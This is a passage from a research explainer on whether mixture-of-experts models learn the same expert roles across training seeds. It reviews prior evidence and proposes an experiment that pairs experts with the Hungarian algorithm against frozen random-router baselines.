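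*PRISM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did match experts one to one across seeds, but in a vision model. The model is trained to imitate three other vision models, and its router receives a signal indicating which one the model is imitating. Each MoE layer has 15 routed experts. When these were paired across seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, groups of experts preferred the same one of the three models in every seed. Their preferences were sharper in the early and middle layers than in the deepest one.

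They present this as heat maps, without a similarity score or a chance level. If they paired the experts by these same preferences, the maps would look similar for any seeds in which some experts favoured each of the three models. Preferences are weaker in the deepest layer however the experts are paired, so that pattern is better evidence of something that recurs. But a router that is given the identity of the model to imitate has ready-made categories, and a language model's router normally has no such signal for law or Java.

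For language models, the direct evidence comes from two seeds of a small model with single-neuron experts. There seems to be no similar evidence for models with billions of parameters and full-sized experts. Token classes such as punctuation and verbs do appear in the expert lists of many separately developed models, which suggests that routers tend to separate these classes in every run. But researchers often chose the lists by hand, and the lists can't show whether most of a model's experts would reappear in another run.

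### An experiment on recurring roles

A convincing test would follow all experts, not just the striking ones, and would separate learned roles from those that chance or the vocabulary would produce:

1. Train one architecture with five seeds, each setting the starting weights and the order of the data. Train it again with one of these seeds and a new machine layout. For comparison, train two models with different frozen random routers.
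2. Run the same labelled documents through all the models and record which experts run for each token. These records are comparable between seeds, unlike the weights.
3. Use half of the documents to pair the experts of each two models with the Hungarian algorithm, according to how often they run on the same tokens. Include neighbouring layers in the search, because a role might move up or down a layer.
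4. On the other half, measure how often the paired experts run together and whether they have similar lifts for the same classes.
5. Switch off each expert and its partner in their own models, and check whether predictions get worse on the same kinds of text.
6. Write a description of an expert in one model and test whether it predicts when the partner runs.

Suppose each layer has 64 experts and k = 8, with an even load. By chance, an expert's partner would run on 12.5 per cent of that expert's tokens. Suppose also that, on the second half of the documents, partners share 50 per cent of their tokens in the trained models and 40 per cent in the two models with frozen random routers. Most of the agreement would then come from similar hidden states rather than what the routers learned, so the 50 per cent figure alone would not be strong evidence of recurring roles. Comparing the model that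 has the new layout with its original would help show how much agreement to expect when only rounding differs.

To test whether the division of tokens recurs, researchers could also count how many experts each pair of tokens shares in one model and compare this with the count in another. They would not have to pair experts across the models. If "hurricane" and "cyclone" share most of their experts in every seed, while "hurricane" and "tennis" share few, the models divide these words similarly, even if their experts are numbered differently. This measure would also need the frozen routers as a baseline.

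A small version would take little compute, since one of Xin's smallest models trained in about 13 minutes on a single older GPU. But such a model has seen only 20 million tokens and may not yet have developed the roles reported in larger models. Ternovtsii and Bilak plan to release the checkpoints of their models, which trained on 1.64 billion tokens. Those models include three seeds for each of the five routers, so they would allow a first test of steps 2 to 6 with no new training except for the frozen routers with a second seed.
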